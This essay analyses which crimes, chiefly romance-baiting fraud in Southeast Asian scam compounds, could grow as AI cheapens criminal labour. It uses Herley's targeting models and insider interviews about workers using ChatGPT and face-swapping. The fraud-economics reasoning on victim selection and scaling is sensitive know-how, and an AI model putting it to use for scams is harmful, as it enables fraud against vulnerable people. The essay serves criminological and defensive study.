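# Crimes limited by human labour, and which of them could grow with AI

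## What it means for a crime to be limited by labour

Many crimes take hours of ordinary work, such as talking to a victim, reading stolen files, writing threats and keeping track of who has paid. For some of them, the amount of this work available limits how many an offender can commit. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to get software to do much of this work at a low price. Criminologists have since been asking which crimes will grow as a result.

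Frauds differ in how much labour each extra victim takes. Someone who sends spam advertising fake pills writes one message and emails it to millions of addresses. Each extra recipient costs almost nothing and the sender never has to talk to anybody, so the campaign can be profitable even if nearly everyone deletes the message. In romance-baiting, the fraudster builds a close relationship with the victim over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims of this trade. Much of it runs from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, which are guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, have to carry out online fraud. Operators first send casual opening messages in bulk. They then spend weeks or months exchanging personal messages with the victim,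 taking an interest in the victim's day, sharing an invented life story and slowly bringing up money. Finally, senior staff take over and talk the victim into investing, often after letting a few small withdrawals go through. Doubling the number of victims in the middle stage roughly doubles the hours of conversation required.

### The test

An offence is labour-limited if its volume would rise when the offender's working time became cheaper and nothing else changed. Making that time nearly free would hardly increase pill spam, since the sender already spends very little time on each recipient. It would probably increase romance-baiting, and the best sign of this is how carefully the operators ration their time. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, workers had to find out a target's age, job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and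 the team then decided whether to go on. They dropped people who had little money, kept doubting or rarely answered. An offender with unlimited hours would have little reason to give up on somebody for being slow to reply.

The test is not a measure of how laborious an offence is. A very laborious offence can fail it, because something other than labour runs out first. The input in shortest supply is the bottleneck. Suppose each fraud takes *h* hours of work and uses up *a* bank accounts belonging to money mules, people whose accounts receive and pass on criminal proceeds. A group with *H* hours and *A* accounts a week can then complete at most

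*N* = min(*H*/*h*, *A*/*a*)

frauds. To put invented numbers on it, let the group have 1,000 hours and 30 accounts, and let each fraud take 50 hours and one account. It completes 20 frauds. Make the hours free and it completes 30, and there it stops. If the same group had only 15 accounts, it would complete 15 frauds before the change and 15 after it, however much time its members spent typing.

The formula is only a first approximation, because real offenders can substitute one resource for another. They can use spare hours to recruit more mules, or buy something they would otherwise have had to make. Cheap labour may therefore ease a bottleneck that seemed to have nothing to do with labour.

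The condition "nothing else changed" also matters, because other limits can stop a labour-limited offence from growing. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses an account of criminal innovation by Anderson and colleagues with six stages: preconditions, barriers to entry, pathways to scale, bottlenecks, weak or absent defenders, and finally saturation, when offenders compete for the same victims or resources until growth stops. An offence can pass the test for being labour-limited and still saturate. In forum posts that Hughes and colleagues read, some romance fraudsters were already complaining that potential victims had grown warier of anything that looked automated, and that others now went to chatbots for company.

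### The steps of a crime and what they require

Finding the bottleneck in a crime requires knowing its steps. Criminologist Derek Cornish's 1994 paper *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* proposed describing each type of crime as a script, an ordered series of scenes with roles, props and locations. The idea comes from cognitive science, where the standard example is a restaurant visit: enter, wait for a seat, order, eat, pay, leave. A crime script runs from preparation, through entry to the setting and the main act, to the aftermath and exit, and the main act is often a small part of it. For a professional car thief, Cornish lists theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal, and a failure at any of these can ruin the whole enterprise. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing sets out a joyrider's script in the same way, with a countermeasure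 for each step: an immobiliser to prevent the car from starting, an attendant or barrier at the car park exit, and a tracking system afterwards. Because these countermeasures act on different steps, cheap labour at one step does not remove the barrier at the next.

Cornish also pointed out that crime scripts differ from restaurant scripts because some participants are unwilling or don't know they are taking part. A waiter helps the diner along, but a victim may hesitate, ask questions or stop answering. Experienced offenders therefore have alternative responses ready. Bulk-mail software has none, which largely explains why people had to handle conversations with victims for so long. Cornish also warned against generalising from broad categories of crime. "Fraud", for example, includes both pill spam and romance-baiting, for which the test gives opposite results.

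Scripts describe the offender's side of a crime. Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson put forward in 1979, adds the other people involved. In this theory, a crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is there to prevent it. Cohen and Felson used it to explain why theft and burglary rose in the United States after the Second World War even as living standards improved. People spent more time away from home and owned more light, valuable goods, so crime could rise without any change in the number of people inclined to commit it. In the theory's terms, cheap labour makes meetings between offenders and targets more frequent, because one offender can be in touch with hundreds of people at once. But it doesn't increase the number of viable targets, meaning people or organisations from whom an attempt would yield a gain, and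 it doesn't remove guardians, such as a bank's fraud team or a daughter who asks about her father's new friend.

Offenders can exploit an opportunity only if they have the resources for it (Ekblom and Tilley, 2000, *Going equipped. Criminology, situational crime prevention and the resourceful offender*). Seven resources cover most cases: working hours, skill, a way to reach victims, accounts and identities, physical presence, trust among offenders, and cash-out (turning stolen money, data or access into funds the offender can spend).

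Hours and skill can partly substitute for each other. The compounds gave new workers scripted dialogues to copy and paste, which let them use people with no experience of fraud. Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill has mattered less in computer crime than outsiders suppose, because most offenders use services, templates and code made by others. Reaching victims also requires phone numbers or profiles on platforms that try to block fakes. Identities for opening such profiles cost the romance-baiters $70 to $100 each, according to Gressel and colleagues, and one trafficked worker had heard that a copy of a fake investment site cost a little over $200. These prices are small when a victim loses tens of thousands of dollars, but they would make a fraud that brings in $20 a time unprofitable.

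Physical presence is the plainest limit, since a car thief has to stand beside the car. Trust is a less obvious one, because offenders cannot take each other to court and often cheat each other. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues read, fake offers of access to AI accounts became noticeably more common in the first half of 2026. Cashing out is only partly a matter of labour. Hughes and colleagues count the "boring" work of administration, cashing out and managing customers among the main obstacles to growth for criminal businesses. Software may take over some of the bookkeeping, but it does not supply a bank account in somebody else's name.

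### What AI can now supply

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Whoever deploys it can give it a persona and a set of rules, and it will keep to them over many exchanges, refer back to earlier details and respond sympathetically. It doesn't need feelings to do this, because the text it learned from contains many examples of sympathy. It can also translate, improve clumsy prose and sort through documents. A language model can therefore do work that would otherwise take people many hours, including some work that requires skill.

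Voice cloning software produces speech that sounds like a particular person. Maras's *AI crime* describes frauds in which a grandparent gets a distressing call saying that a grandchild needs money at once. Some victims of such calls believed they had heard a relative screaming for help. Investigators or victims only suspected that the audio was cloned, but research recorded in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks, suggests that listeners can mistake AI-generated voices for real ones, according to JD Supra's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

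An AI agent is a language model set up to take a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, uses an older definition of software agents that requires autonomy, social ability, reactivity and initiative. A bare language model lacks initiative because it only responds to messages. An agent adds memory, a schedule and the ability to start a conversation, and fraudsters also rely on these in their daily work. Campedelli also uses Hayward and Maas's division into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. Cheap criminal labour belongs to the first group because a person commits the offence and the machine does part of the work.

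### Four ways cheaper labour can raise crime

The simplest way is through more attempts, where an attempt is one approach to one potential victim, successful or not. A few of the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed described pilots in which one worker used a language model to answer several victims at once. Outside personal fraud, Hughes and colleagues found that search-engine spammers also used language models to produce more web pages as their income per page fell.

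An offender can also use the saved labour to make better attempts. Spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive message written for one recipient, has always relied on better attempts, each needing an evening's research. Romance-baiters use models to write in languages they do not speak and to sound like the rich professionals they pretend to be. Some forum users have even moved to fewer, more careful conversations, because low-effort automated ones had flooded their market. If this became common, losses could rise while the number of attempts fell, and anyone who counted only messages would miss the increase.

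Some people could not have offended before because they lacked the skill or the language. The evidence on whether AI changes this seems to conflict. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that accessible tools have "substantially lowered the barrier to creating harmful synthetic content at scale". Hughes and colleagues, however, found little sign that novices were using AI to become capable hackers; beginners got more out of ready-made scripts. Both findings can be true because they concern different skills. Making fake sexual images once took real skill with software, and in 2023 a forum seller could still charge a dollar for each one. Beginners had been able to break into computers with other people's tools for years, so AI had less of a barrier to lower.

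The last possibility is that some offences become worth the effort for the first time. Reading ten thousand stolen emails to find one embarrassing secret makes sense if the owner is a company director. If the owner is a school caretaker, the hours of reading used to cost more than the caretaker could pay. If the reading costs only a few pence, the crime may become profitable. This is the most worrying of the four possibilities and has the least evidence. Hughes and colleagues found no new criminal business models on the forums beyond talk about news stories, though an offender who had discovered one would have good reason to keep quiet.

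### The offences and the evidence

Fraud is an obvious candidate because so much of it is conversation. Besides romance-baiting and spear phishing, it includes voice phishing (deceiving people by telephone to get money or information) and authorised payment fraud, in which the offender tricks the victim into making the payment personally. Extortion and blackmail require reading as well as talking. They include sextortion, the threat to publish real or fabricated sexual images. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists scams, fraud, blackmail, extortion and the production of sexual images without consent among the documented criminal uses of AI-generated content. Offenders who commit harassment, stalking and sexual image abuse often don't want money, so they don't face the cash-out bottleneck that limits fraud. False claims,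 theft, drug dealing and money laundering are useful comparisons because they range from almost pure paperwork to physical work on the street.

No single kind of evidence settles how these offences respond to cheaper labour. Economic theory can show whether an offence should become more or less common when one of its costs falls, but seldom by how much. Studies of criminals at work show which tasks take up their time and which they have handed to machines, but the findings depend on which criminals are studied. Hughes and colleagues drew on nearly 98,000 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025, with a further sample up to July 2026, and concluded that AI had changed rather little. The forums they studied are open to anyone, and professional fraud groups do not discuss business there. Gressel and colleagues studied professional groups and found that they used AI daily, but the study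 covered only one region and one trade, and relied mostly on survivors who had worked in the lowest ranks.

Experiments show what a model can do with a willing operator and a cooperative setting, but Hughes and colleagues rightly object that a well-funded laboratory is a poor guide to what an ordinary offender will find worth the trouble. Case reports prove that something has happened at least once, but they don't show how often. Maras notes that no country-by-country standard exists for recording crimes that involve AI, so there is very little to count beyond court cases, press releases and news stories. Crime statistics can show whether an offence has grown, but they rarely record whether the offender used AI. Evaluations of defences show whether a particular measure reduced completed offences, but usually at a time when attackers still had to write everything themselves.

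## How the cost of each attempt decides who is attacked

Most people who use the internet neglect basic precautions, yet in any given year most of them lose nothing by it. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues that this is because an attempt on most people would cost more than it brought in. AI changes that cost, and his reasoning can also be used to calculate what happens when attempts become cheap.

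Herley classifies attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. In a scalable attack, such as spam, the cost hardly depends on that number, so *C*(2*N*) is much less than 2*C*(*N*), where *C*(*N*) is the cost of attacking *N* people. In a non-scalable attack, every person takes effort, so *C*(2*N*) = 2*C*(*N*). One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, the same money would have paid for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of 386 people.

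She would have to make up for that with a higher success rate or richer victims. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a personalised one. That 4.5-fold improvement is far too small to offset a nearly million-fold shortfall in reach, so she needs victims worth far more than the average and some way of identifying them.

AI lowers the price of a conversation but doesn't make conversation scalable by this definition. Each conversation with a language model uses computing time, so a thousand still cost roughly a thousand times as much as one. At an invented price of 40 cents each, $2,800 would pay for 7,000 conversations instead of 386. That is 50,000 times fewer than the spammer's emails, so the offender still has a reason to choose targets carefully, though a weaker one than before.

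### Choosing whom to attack

A model in Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) lets us work out how much weaker. In a population of *N* people, a fraction *d*, called the victim density, are viable targets. An attempt on a viable target yields a net gain of *G*, and an attempt on anyone else wastes *C*. The offender can't see who is viable, so they score each person on how promising they look, based on things like address, occupation or past behaviour, and attack everyone above some threshold.

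Two rates describe the result. The true positive rate, *tp*, is the share of viable targets the offender attacks. The false positive rate, *fp*, is the share of everyone else the offender attacks. The expected profit is the gain from the viable targets minus the cost of the wasted attempts:

*R* = [*d* · *tp* · *G* − (1 − *d*) · *fp* · *C*] · *N*

Attacking everyone makes both rates equal to 1. The profit is then positive if *dG* is greater than (1 − *d*)*C*, which rearranges to

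*d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*)

For example, if one person in a hundred is viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs. Spam easily meets this condition because *C* is close to zero, but a fraud that takes somebody a whole evening usually doesn't.

An offender who can't profitably attack everyone has to choose a threshold score and attack only the people above it. Lowering the threshold adds both victims and wasted attempts. Plotting *tp* against *fp* for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve is steep at first, because very high scores are much more common among viable targets than among other people, and it flattens as the offender moves on to less promising prospects. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen viable target has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-viable person. The AUC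 is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

Now suppose the offender lowers the threshold slightly. The extra victims bring in *d* · *G* · Δ*tp* per head of population, and the extra failures cost (1 − *d*) · *C* · Δ*fp*. Lowering it further pays until these two amounts are equal, which happens where the slope of the curve is

Δ*tp*/Δ*fp* = ((1 − *d*)/*d*) · (*C*/*G*)

When this number is large, the offender stays on the steep part of the curve and attacks very few people. As *C* falls, the number falls too, and the offender moves down the list. The equation also implies that the offender will accept up to *G*/*C* failed attempts to get one more victim. If the gain is $2,000, that means 100 failures when each attempt costs $20, and 5,000 when each costs 40 cents.

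Scarcity of viable targets has a strong effect in the opposite direction. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost and the AUC is 0.9. The most profitable policy makes victims of 8.18% of the population if one person in ten is viable, and 0.34% if one in a hundred is. A tenfold drop in viable targets cuts the number of victims 24-fold because the offender also has to be choosier.

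Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014) describes the same difficulty in terms of what the offender has to know. If one person in 10,000 is viable and one attempt in 20 must succeed for the crime to pay, the offender must find some visible feature that is about 500 times as common among viable targets as among other people. For comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, and researchers have had decades and millions of cases to improve the test. If cheap labour made one success in 1,000 attempts enough to pay, the offender could choose targets much less accurately, using a feature only ten times as common among viable targets.

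### Why a scammer might want to sound implausible

The title of the 2012 paper refers to emails that promise a share of a corrupt official's millions. On a website that collects these emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named other West African countries. A scammer who wanted as many replies as possible would surely name a place less known for scams.

But sending the emails takes almost no money or work. The work begins when somebody replies and the scammer has to write back, perhaps many times. Most people who would answer a believable letter would see through the fraud before they paid, and the scammer would lose *C* on each of them. An absurd letter deters these people from replying. The few who do reply are the most likely to send money, so the letter picks out targets as the score would.

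Herley did not compare the profits from believable and absurd letters, so this explanation fits the facts but is untested. Scammers may just be copying each other. Romance-baiters don't open with anything absurd, but they also drop unpromising people before the labour-intensive part begins.

If replying costs the scammer nothing (*C* = 0), the best slope is zero. The scammer then has no reason to put anybody off, so he answers everyone and does better with a letter that a sensible person might believe. As software takes over the replies, opening messages should therefore become more plausible, and scammers should take longer to give up on doubters. Researchers could check both predictions. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), which used Reddit data to study scams sent to mobile phones, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in those that depend on getting a reply. Chatbots became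 widely available at the same time. The rise is in the expected direction, but the timing alone can't show whether chatbots wrote any of the messages.

### What happens when an attempt costs 40 cents instead of $20

The figures in this example are invented. A successful fraud nets $2,000, and a wasted attempt costs $20 when a person does the talking and $0.40 when software does. Scores follow a normal distribution among viable targets and among everyone else, with the same spread, but the average for viable targets is 1.81 standard deviations higher. That gives an AUC of 0.9. (The text of the 2012 paper has 1.18, evidently a misprint, since the curve it plots fits 1.81.)

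For scores like these, the best threshold is 0.906 + ln(*s*)/1.81, where *s* is the slope from the formula above. With one viable target in 1,000 and a cost of $20 per attempt, the slope is 999 × 20/2,000, or about 10, and the threshold is 2.18. About 35.8% of viable targets and 1.5% of other people score above that threshold. The other rows are calculated the same way. Both populations contain 1,000 viable targets.

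| Viable targets | Population | Cost of a wasted attempt | People contacted | Victims | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | $20 | 15,000 | 358 | $421,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | $0.40 | 493,000 | 964 | $1,730,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 million | $20 | 120 | 2 | $1,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 million | $0.40 | 525,000 | 228 | $245,000 |

Where viable targets are fairly common, the number of victims rises by a factor of 2.7. It can't rise much further, because people working by hand had already found over a third of the viable targets. Where viable targets are rare, the same fall in cost produces more than a hundred times as many victims. At $20 an attempt, the offence was barely worth starting, and the best plan was to approach only 120 people out of 100 million. Offences with rare viable targets could therefore grow the most as labour gets cheaper. Past crime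 figures are also the least useful guide to these offences, because so few of them occurred.

Attempts grow much faster than victims in both populations. They rise about 33-fold in the smaller one and more than 4,000-fold in the larger one, because the offender now tolerates up to 5,000 failures for one extra success. In the smaller population, the number of victims would not quite triple, so a police force that counted victims would see a much smaller increase than a phone company that counted fraudulent messages.

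Choosing victims well also matters less when each attempt costs less. At $20 per attempt, attacking everyone pays only if more than one person in 101 is viable. At 40 cents, it pays if more than one in 5,001 is. A group that contacted all one million people in the smaller population would make $1.6 million, nearly as much as the $1.73 million it could make by choosing carefully. A group that attacked everyone in the larger population would still lose a great deal of money.

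The example leaves out the cost of scoring people, which Herley's model treats as negligible. That is reasonable when an attempt costs $20 but much less so when it costs 40 cents. If looking up and scoring each person cost a tenth of a cent, covering 100 million people would cost $100,000, about two-fifths of the profit in the last row. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Herley, makes a related point about passwords. An attacker who knows the name of somebody's dog may occasionally get into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Software that reads public profiles cheaply would lower that cost too, though the offender would still have to find profiles to read.

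Better scoring might even help an offender more than cheap conversation. On Herley's figures, an offender in the larger population whose scores had an AUC of 0.99 would find about 32% of the viable targets, or 320 victims, while still paying $20 for each failure. The offender with cheap software and ordinary scores would find 228. Herley doubts that anyone could judge rare victims so accurately, because learning to recognise them might take hundreds of known examples, and an offender has few because such victims are rare. Perhaps a language model would need fewer examples because it has learned a good deal about people from other text, but that is a guess.

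Cheap attempts also protect an offender from bad luck, which averages like those in the table don't show. Suppose each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds. After 1,000 attempts, there is a 37% chance that the offender has spent $20,000 without finding a single victim. Herley calculates that someone who starts with $10,000 has a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. At 40 cents an attempt, $10,000 pays for 25,000 attempts, and it would be practically impossible for all of them to fail. This mainly benefits beginners and small groups, since large organisations could already survive bad months.

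### Rivals and wary victims

This section has so far considered a single offender, but AI may also bring in people who would otherwise not have tried. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore estimates the volume of attacks by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes. Its models produced the largest increases for a phishing scenario and a data-breach scenario, and a decrease for espionage by the most capable attackers.

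However, more attackers do not necessarily mean more victims. Suppose several identical groups target the smaller population in the example from the same list, and each viable target has money to lose only once. At $20 an attempt, two groups can share the 358 victims and both make a profit, but if a third joined, all three would lose money. At 40 cents, nine groups could profit. Total attempts would then rise from 30,000 to about 4.4 million, but the nine groups together would have 964 victims, the same number as one group working alone at that cost. Most of the extra attempts would be on people whom another group had already robbed or given up on.

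Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, had already applied this kind of reasoning to phishing, using the economics of fishing grounds. The money that people can be tricked out of forms a pool, which refills at a limited rate. Phishers take little if they put in little effort, but also if they put in so much that they keep the pool nearly empty. The amount they can go on stealing, *H*(*E*), therefore rises with total effort *E* up to a peak, then falls. A single owner would hold effort at or below the peak. But nobody owns the pool, so newcomers keep joining as long as an hour of phishing pays more than *a*, the cost of that hour including what they could earn elsewhere. They stop when *H*(*E*) = *aE*, at which point phishers as a group earn no more than they gave up to phish.

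A tool that makes phishing easier lowers *a* and draws in more effort. If effort is already past the point where total takings peak, the extra effort reduces them. Herley and Florêncio therefore concluded that better tools had probably reduced the amount phishers stole, and that a growing volume of phishing emails was a sign that phishers were earning little. They estimated annual losses in the United States at $61 million, about a fiftieth of a widely quoted survey figure, but warned that their estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The theory predicts low losses, but losses would also be low if banks were good at stopping transfers, so they are weak evidence for the theory.

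Whether the argument applies to a labour-limited offence depends on which side of the peak in total theft the offence starts from. In an invented example, offenders who put in total effort *E* steal *H*(*E*) = 4*E*(1 − *E*), which peaks at 1 when *E* is 0.5. If an hour of labour costs 3 units, newcomers stop joining when *E* reaches 0.25, and offenders steal 0.75. Reducing the cost to 2 raises the total stolen to 1, but reducing it further to 0.4 lowers the total to 0.36, even though effort rises to 0.9.

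Herley and Florêncio placed phishing beyond the peak partly because a survey had estimated that two-thirds of the population had already received phishing emails. Far fewer people can have spent six weeks talking to a romance-baiter. Their model allows an offence to settle on the rising side of the curve if each attempt takes enough work or if something keeps newcomers out, and frauds that take weeks of conversation seem to meet the first condition. For those frauds, the model predicts that losses will rise before they fall, but it gives no way to estimate how long the rise will last.

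Offenders can also take less as people grow warier. Herley and Florêncio modelled this by having each stolen dollar remove more than a dollar from the pool, since people who have just lost money will be more careful with what is left. People who weren't fooled may also learn from the attempt. Romance fraudsters on the forums that Hughes and colleagues read had already noticed the effect. In the 2012 model, wariness lowers *d*.

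Wariness would have to protect a large share of viable targets to cancel out the fall in the cost of each attempt. In the smaller population of the example, about 60% of them would have to become immune before software found no more victims than people had found by hand, and in the larger one, about 90%. People in the larger population would also have fewer chances to learn wariness, because the offender contacts only about one in 200 of them, compared with almost one in two in the smaller. Wariness should therefore do more to limit frauds that nearly everyone encounters than frauds aimed at a few unusual people. But wariness also does harm, and Herley and Florêncio thought the loss of trust in email and online shopping mattered more than the money phishers stole.

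### What a criminal business needs in order to grow

Even an offence with plenty of victims left may not grow. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercrime as entrepreneurship and uses case studies to examine why some criminal businesses expand and others stay small. Hughes and colleagues take their six stages from this paper and apply them to AI. A fall in *C* mostly affects the early stages. Software that writes fluent English lowers a barrier to entry, and software that talks to fifty people at once provides a route to scale. Rivals and wary victims cause saturation. The bottlenecks and the defenders remain, and Herley's 2012 model explains little about them because it combines everything that happens after the victim gives in into one number, *G*.

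Cash-out is the obvious bottleneck. In his 2014 paper, Herley argues that stealing bank passwords is easy to scale but recruiting money mules isn't, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers and each mule can receive only one or two before further transfers start to bounce. In the smaller population, if each mule account can take two payments, 358 victims use up 179 accounts and 964 use up 482. A group that can't find more than 179 accounts will stay at 358 victims however little its conversations cost. It could still use the spare attempts to look for richer victims, which would raise losses without raising the number of victims.

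Defenders can also stop *C* from falling as far as the price of labour. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models AI agents that pose as victims to find out where a scammer wants the money sent. The scammer has only the conversation to judge whether the victim is real. A scammer who gives up on a real victim loses one payment, but one who trusts an impostor can lose a mule account, because the defender reports it. To use invented numbers again, if one wasted conversation in 1,000 lost the scammer an account worth $500, that would add 50 cents to the average cost of a failure, more than the 40 cents the conversation itself cost.

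Criminal businesses also have to grow out of their own earnings, because they can't raise money from investors to develop an idea that may pay off later. In their summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson and colleagues describe these businesses as trying to run a technology start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". In the rare-victim example, a profit of $1,300 would not have paid for the list of people to approach, let alone the accounts to receive their money. A profit of $245,000 might pay for both, but the offender would have to buy the list before any victim had paid.

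## Inside fraud operations: who does the work and what AI has taken over

Romance-baiting companies use large numbers of people to write friendly messages, a task language models do well. If software replaces criminal labour anywhere, these companies are an obvious place for it to start. Gressel and colleagues looked for signs of this in interviews between 2022 and 2025. They found that workers used AI every day, but no company had replaced them with it.

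### Who does what in a romance-baiting company

Of the 145 insiders, 115 had held low-level jobs, most of whom were trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts. For safety, they took notes instead of making recordings.

A compound resembles a business park. Its managers supply offices, dormitories, food and protection from the local authorities, and several fraud companies may work inside it. The researchers mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and numbers that personnel staff confirmed. About 260 of the staff (87%) contacted targets and built up their trust. The other 40 or so took the targets' money, managed everyone else, laundered the proceeds and ran the technology.

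That split comes from one division and may differ elsewhere, but the separation of roles seems to be general. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic hand-offs between groups of staff. One insider recalled a company of around 100 people in teams of 12, where every newcomer started by using a script to attract "customers". Team leaders answered questions and reported anyone who misbehaved to a punishment team.

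Junior workers may know little about the theft. One said that a manager took over the account as soon as the victim agreed to invest. Another handed victims over once the relationship was stable, and never learned how the company cheated the victims. Companies leave the theft to senior staff because this stage is short and a mistake can waste weeks of conversation. Senior staff have to improvise when a victim resists, and someone also has to fake the investment returns and move the money.

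Workers screen out unpromising targets mainly during first contact and the early part of trust-building. They look for money and for signs that someone will be easy to manipulate, such as loneliness. In Herley's model, the offender scores people before approaching them, which takes almost no effort. Here, workers score people by talking to them, which takes staff time. AI could therefore save a company labour just by holding the first few conversations and collecting the answers, without running a long relationship.

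### What the workers use AI for

In interviews from late 2024 into 2025, the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Managers had told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear that the Chinese government would be watching.

The most common uses were translation, polishing and drafting. Workers wrote to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. One who spoke no English preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because ChatGPT could vary the emotional tone. Others asked it to rewrite a rough draft in the style of an upper-class professional, or gave it the conversation so far and asked for a reply.

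The result of 34 out of 34 is striking, but the sample was small and not random. Even in a random sample of 34, this result would not be surprising if as many as 8% of all workers were non-users. Colleagues in one compound also follow the same orders, so the 34 people may be describing far fewer than 34 companies.

The interviews also don't establish how much time ChatGPT saved. An AI specialist at one syndicate said in November 2024 that language models saved time and made the scripts more convincing, but gave no figures. Translation and polishing mostly supply a skill the worker lacks, so a company can assign almost any worker to almost any market, but the worker doesn't necessarily finish sooner. Drafting does save time, though somebody still has to read the victim's message, copy it into ChatGPT, check the reply and send it.

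AI-altered video had also become routine. One all-male team posed as soldiers and shared a laptop that swapped their faces, so several men could play the same soldier for different victims. A Vietnamese worker used similar software to look Chinese or Japanese. Both cases involved a real person on camera. This fits a 2024 observation by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) that criminal groups in the region preferred to hire human models for video because real-time deepfakes weren't good enough. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), repeats that observation.

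Automation was much rarer. Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described practices such as having a model write varied opening messages or letting one worker answer several victims at once. Some companies used bots to send greetings, and a person took over when somebody replied. Gressel and colleagues saw automation of first contact and early trust-building increase over the final year of their research. They received no reports of software handling the whole trust-building stage or a complete fraud.

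Partial automation could still increase the number of victims considerably. In an invented example, a team spends 1,000 hours screening people who reply and 3,000 hours on relationships with those who pass, and hands over 20 victims to senior staff. If bots did the screening, the team could spend all 4,000 hours on relationships and hand over about 27. If ChatGPT also cut the hours per relationship by a third, it could hand over 40. Senior staff would then have twice as many victims to deal with and might become the bottleneck. A company could promote more juniors, and one survivor remembered team leaders telling workers they might be promoted, but insiders said only the most skilled handled the last stage.

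The messages that reach the public also don't show whether a person or an AI model wrote them. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* found that more than 95% of the scams in its dataset resembled others in meaning but not in sentence structure. A model rewording one script would produce that pattern, but so would several hundred workers each putting the script into their own words.

### How many people do this work

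The number of people in the compounds might fall if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, but the newest UN statements give no total. UN News' *Forced online scams* (2026) reports a July 2026 warning from the International Organization for Migration (IOM) that traffickers force hundreds of thousands of people a year into online fraud. OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* reports that, the same month, UNODC counted people from at least 80 countries and territories in the region's compounds.

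The most recent total, published by OHCHR in February 2026, is at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries. UNICRI's *Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026), a bulletin from a UN crime research institute, still relied on it in September. The evidence behind the total is older. OHCHR's note on the estimate refers to a statement by UN experts from May 2025, an Interpol update from June 2025 and a study by the United States Institute of Peace from May 2024. The list of 66 countries covers cases from January 2023 to March 2025, as a map in UN Geneva's *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia's multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026) shows.

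In April 2025, UNODC wrote of "hundreds of thousands of trafficked victims and complicit individuals", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Southeast Asia*. OHCHR's 2023 figures were at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*.

The totals of 220,000 and 300,000 don't establish growth, because the earlier figures cover two countries and the later one covers all of Southeast Asia. The counting is also very poor. OHCHR notes that of 6,364 people who came out of one special economic zone in Laos between September 2022 and December 2024, only 25 were formally recognised as victims of trafficking. Figures this rough could miss a large rise or fall, so they are not enough to determine whether AI has changed the demand for workers.

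### Captive workers as competition for software

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that companies hadn't automated further because trafficked labour was still cheaper than running conversations through an API, the metered connection that lets a company build a model into its own software.

Captive labour is cheap to obtain. One survivor told OHCHR that his captors offered $300 to $500 for each new recruit, and another heard offers of up to $2,000 at morning assemblies. Companies also make money from the captives themselves, by charging them for food and invented amenities until they are in debt and by selling them to other companies. One family paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar, according to Gressel and colleagues. When a company replaces a captive with software, it loses this income.

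The insiders' claim is still weak evidence about costs. They gave no figures, most of them had worked in jobs where they would never have seen a bill, and the price of using a model of a given quality has been falling. Even if captives were cheaper than AI in early 2025, they might not be now. The claim is also about full automation, and a company that finds it too expensive to hand over every conversation can still find that ChatGPT accounts for its staff are worth the money.

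The revenue each worker brings in may be a better explanation. One estimate that OHCHR cites puts the Mekong region's fraud industry at more than $43.8 billion a year. Divided among 300,000 workers, that is about $146,000 each. Both numbers are shaky, but even a fifth of that, $29,000, would probably be far more than it costs to feed and guard a captive. A company like this gains much more by getting more out of each conversation than by saving on labour. It also has reason to be careful with bots, because a clumsy message could lose a victim who was about to hand over tens of thousands of dollars.

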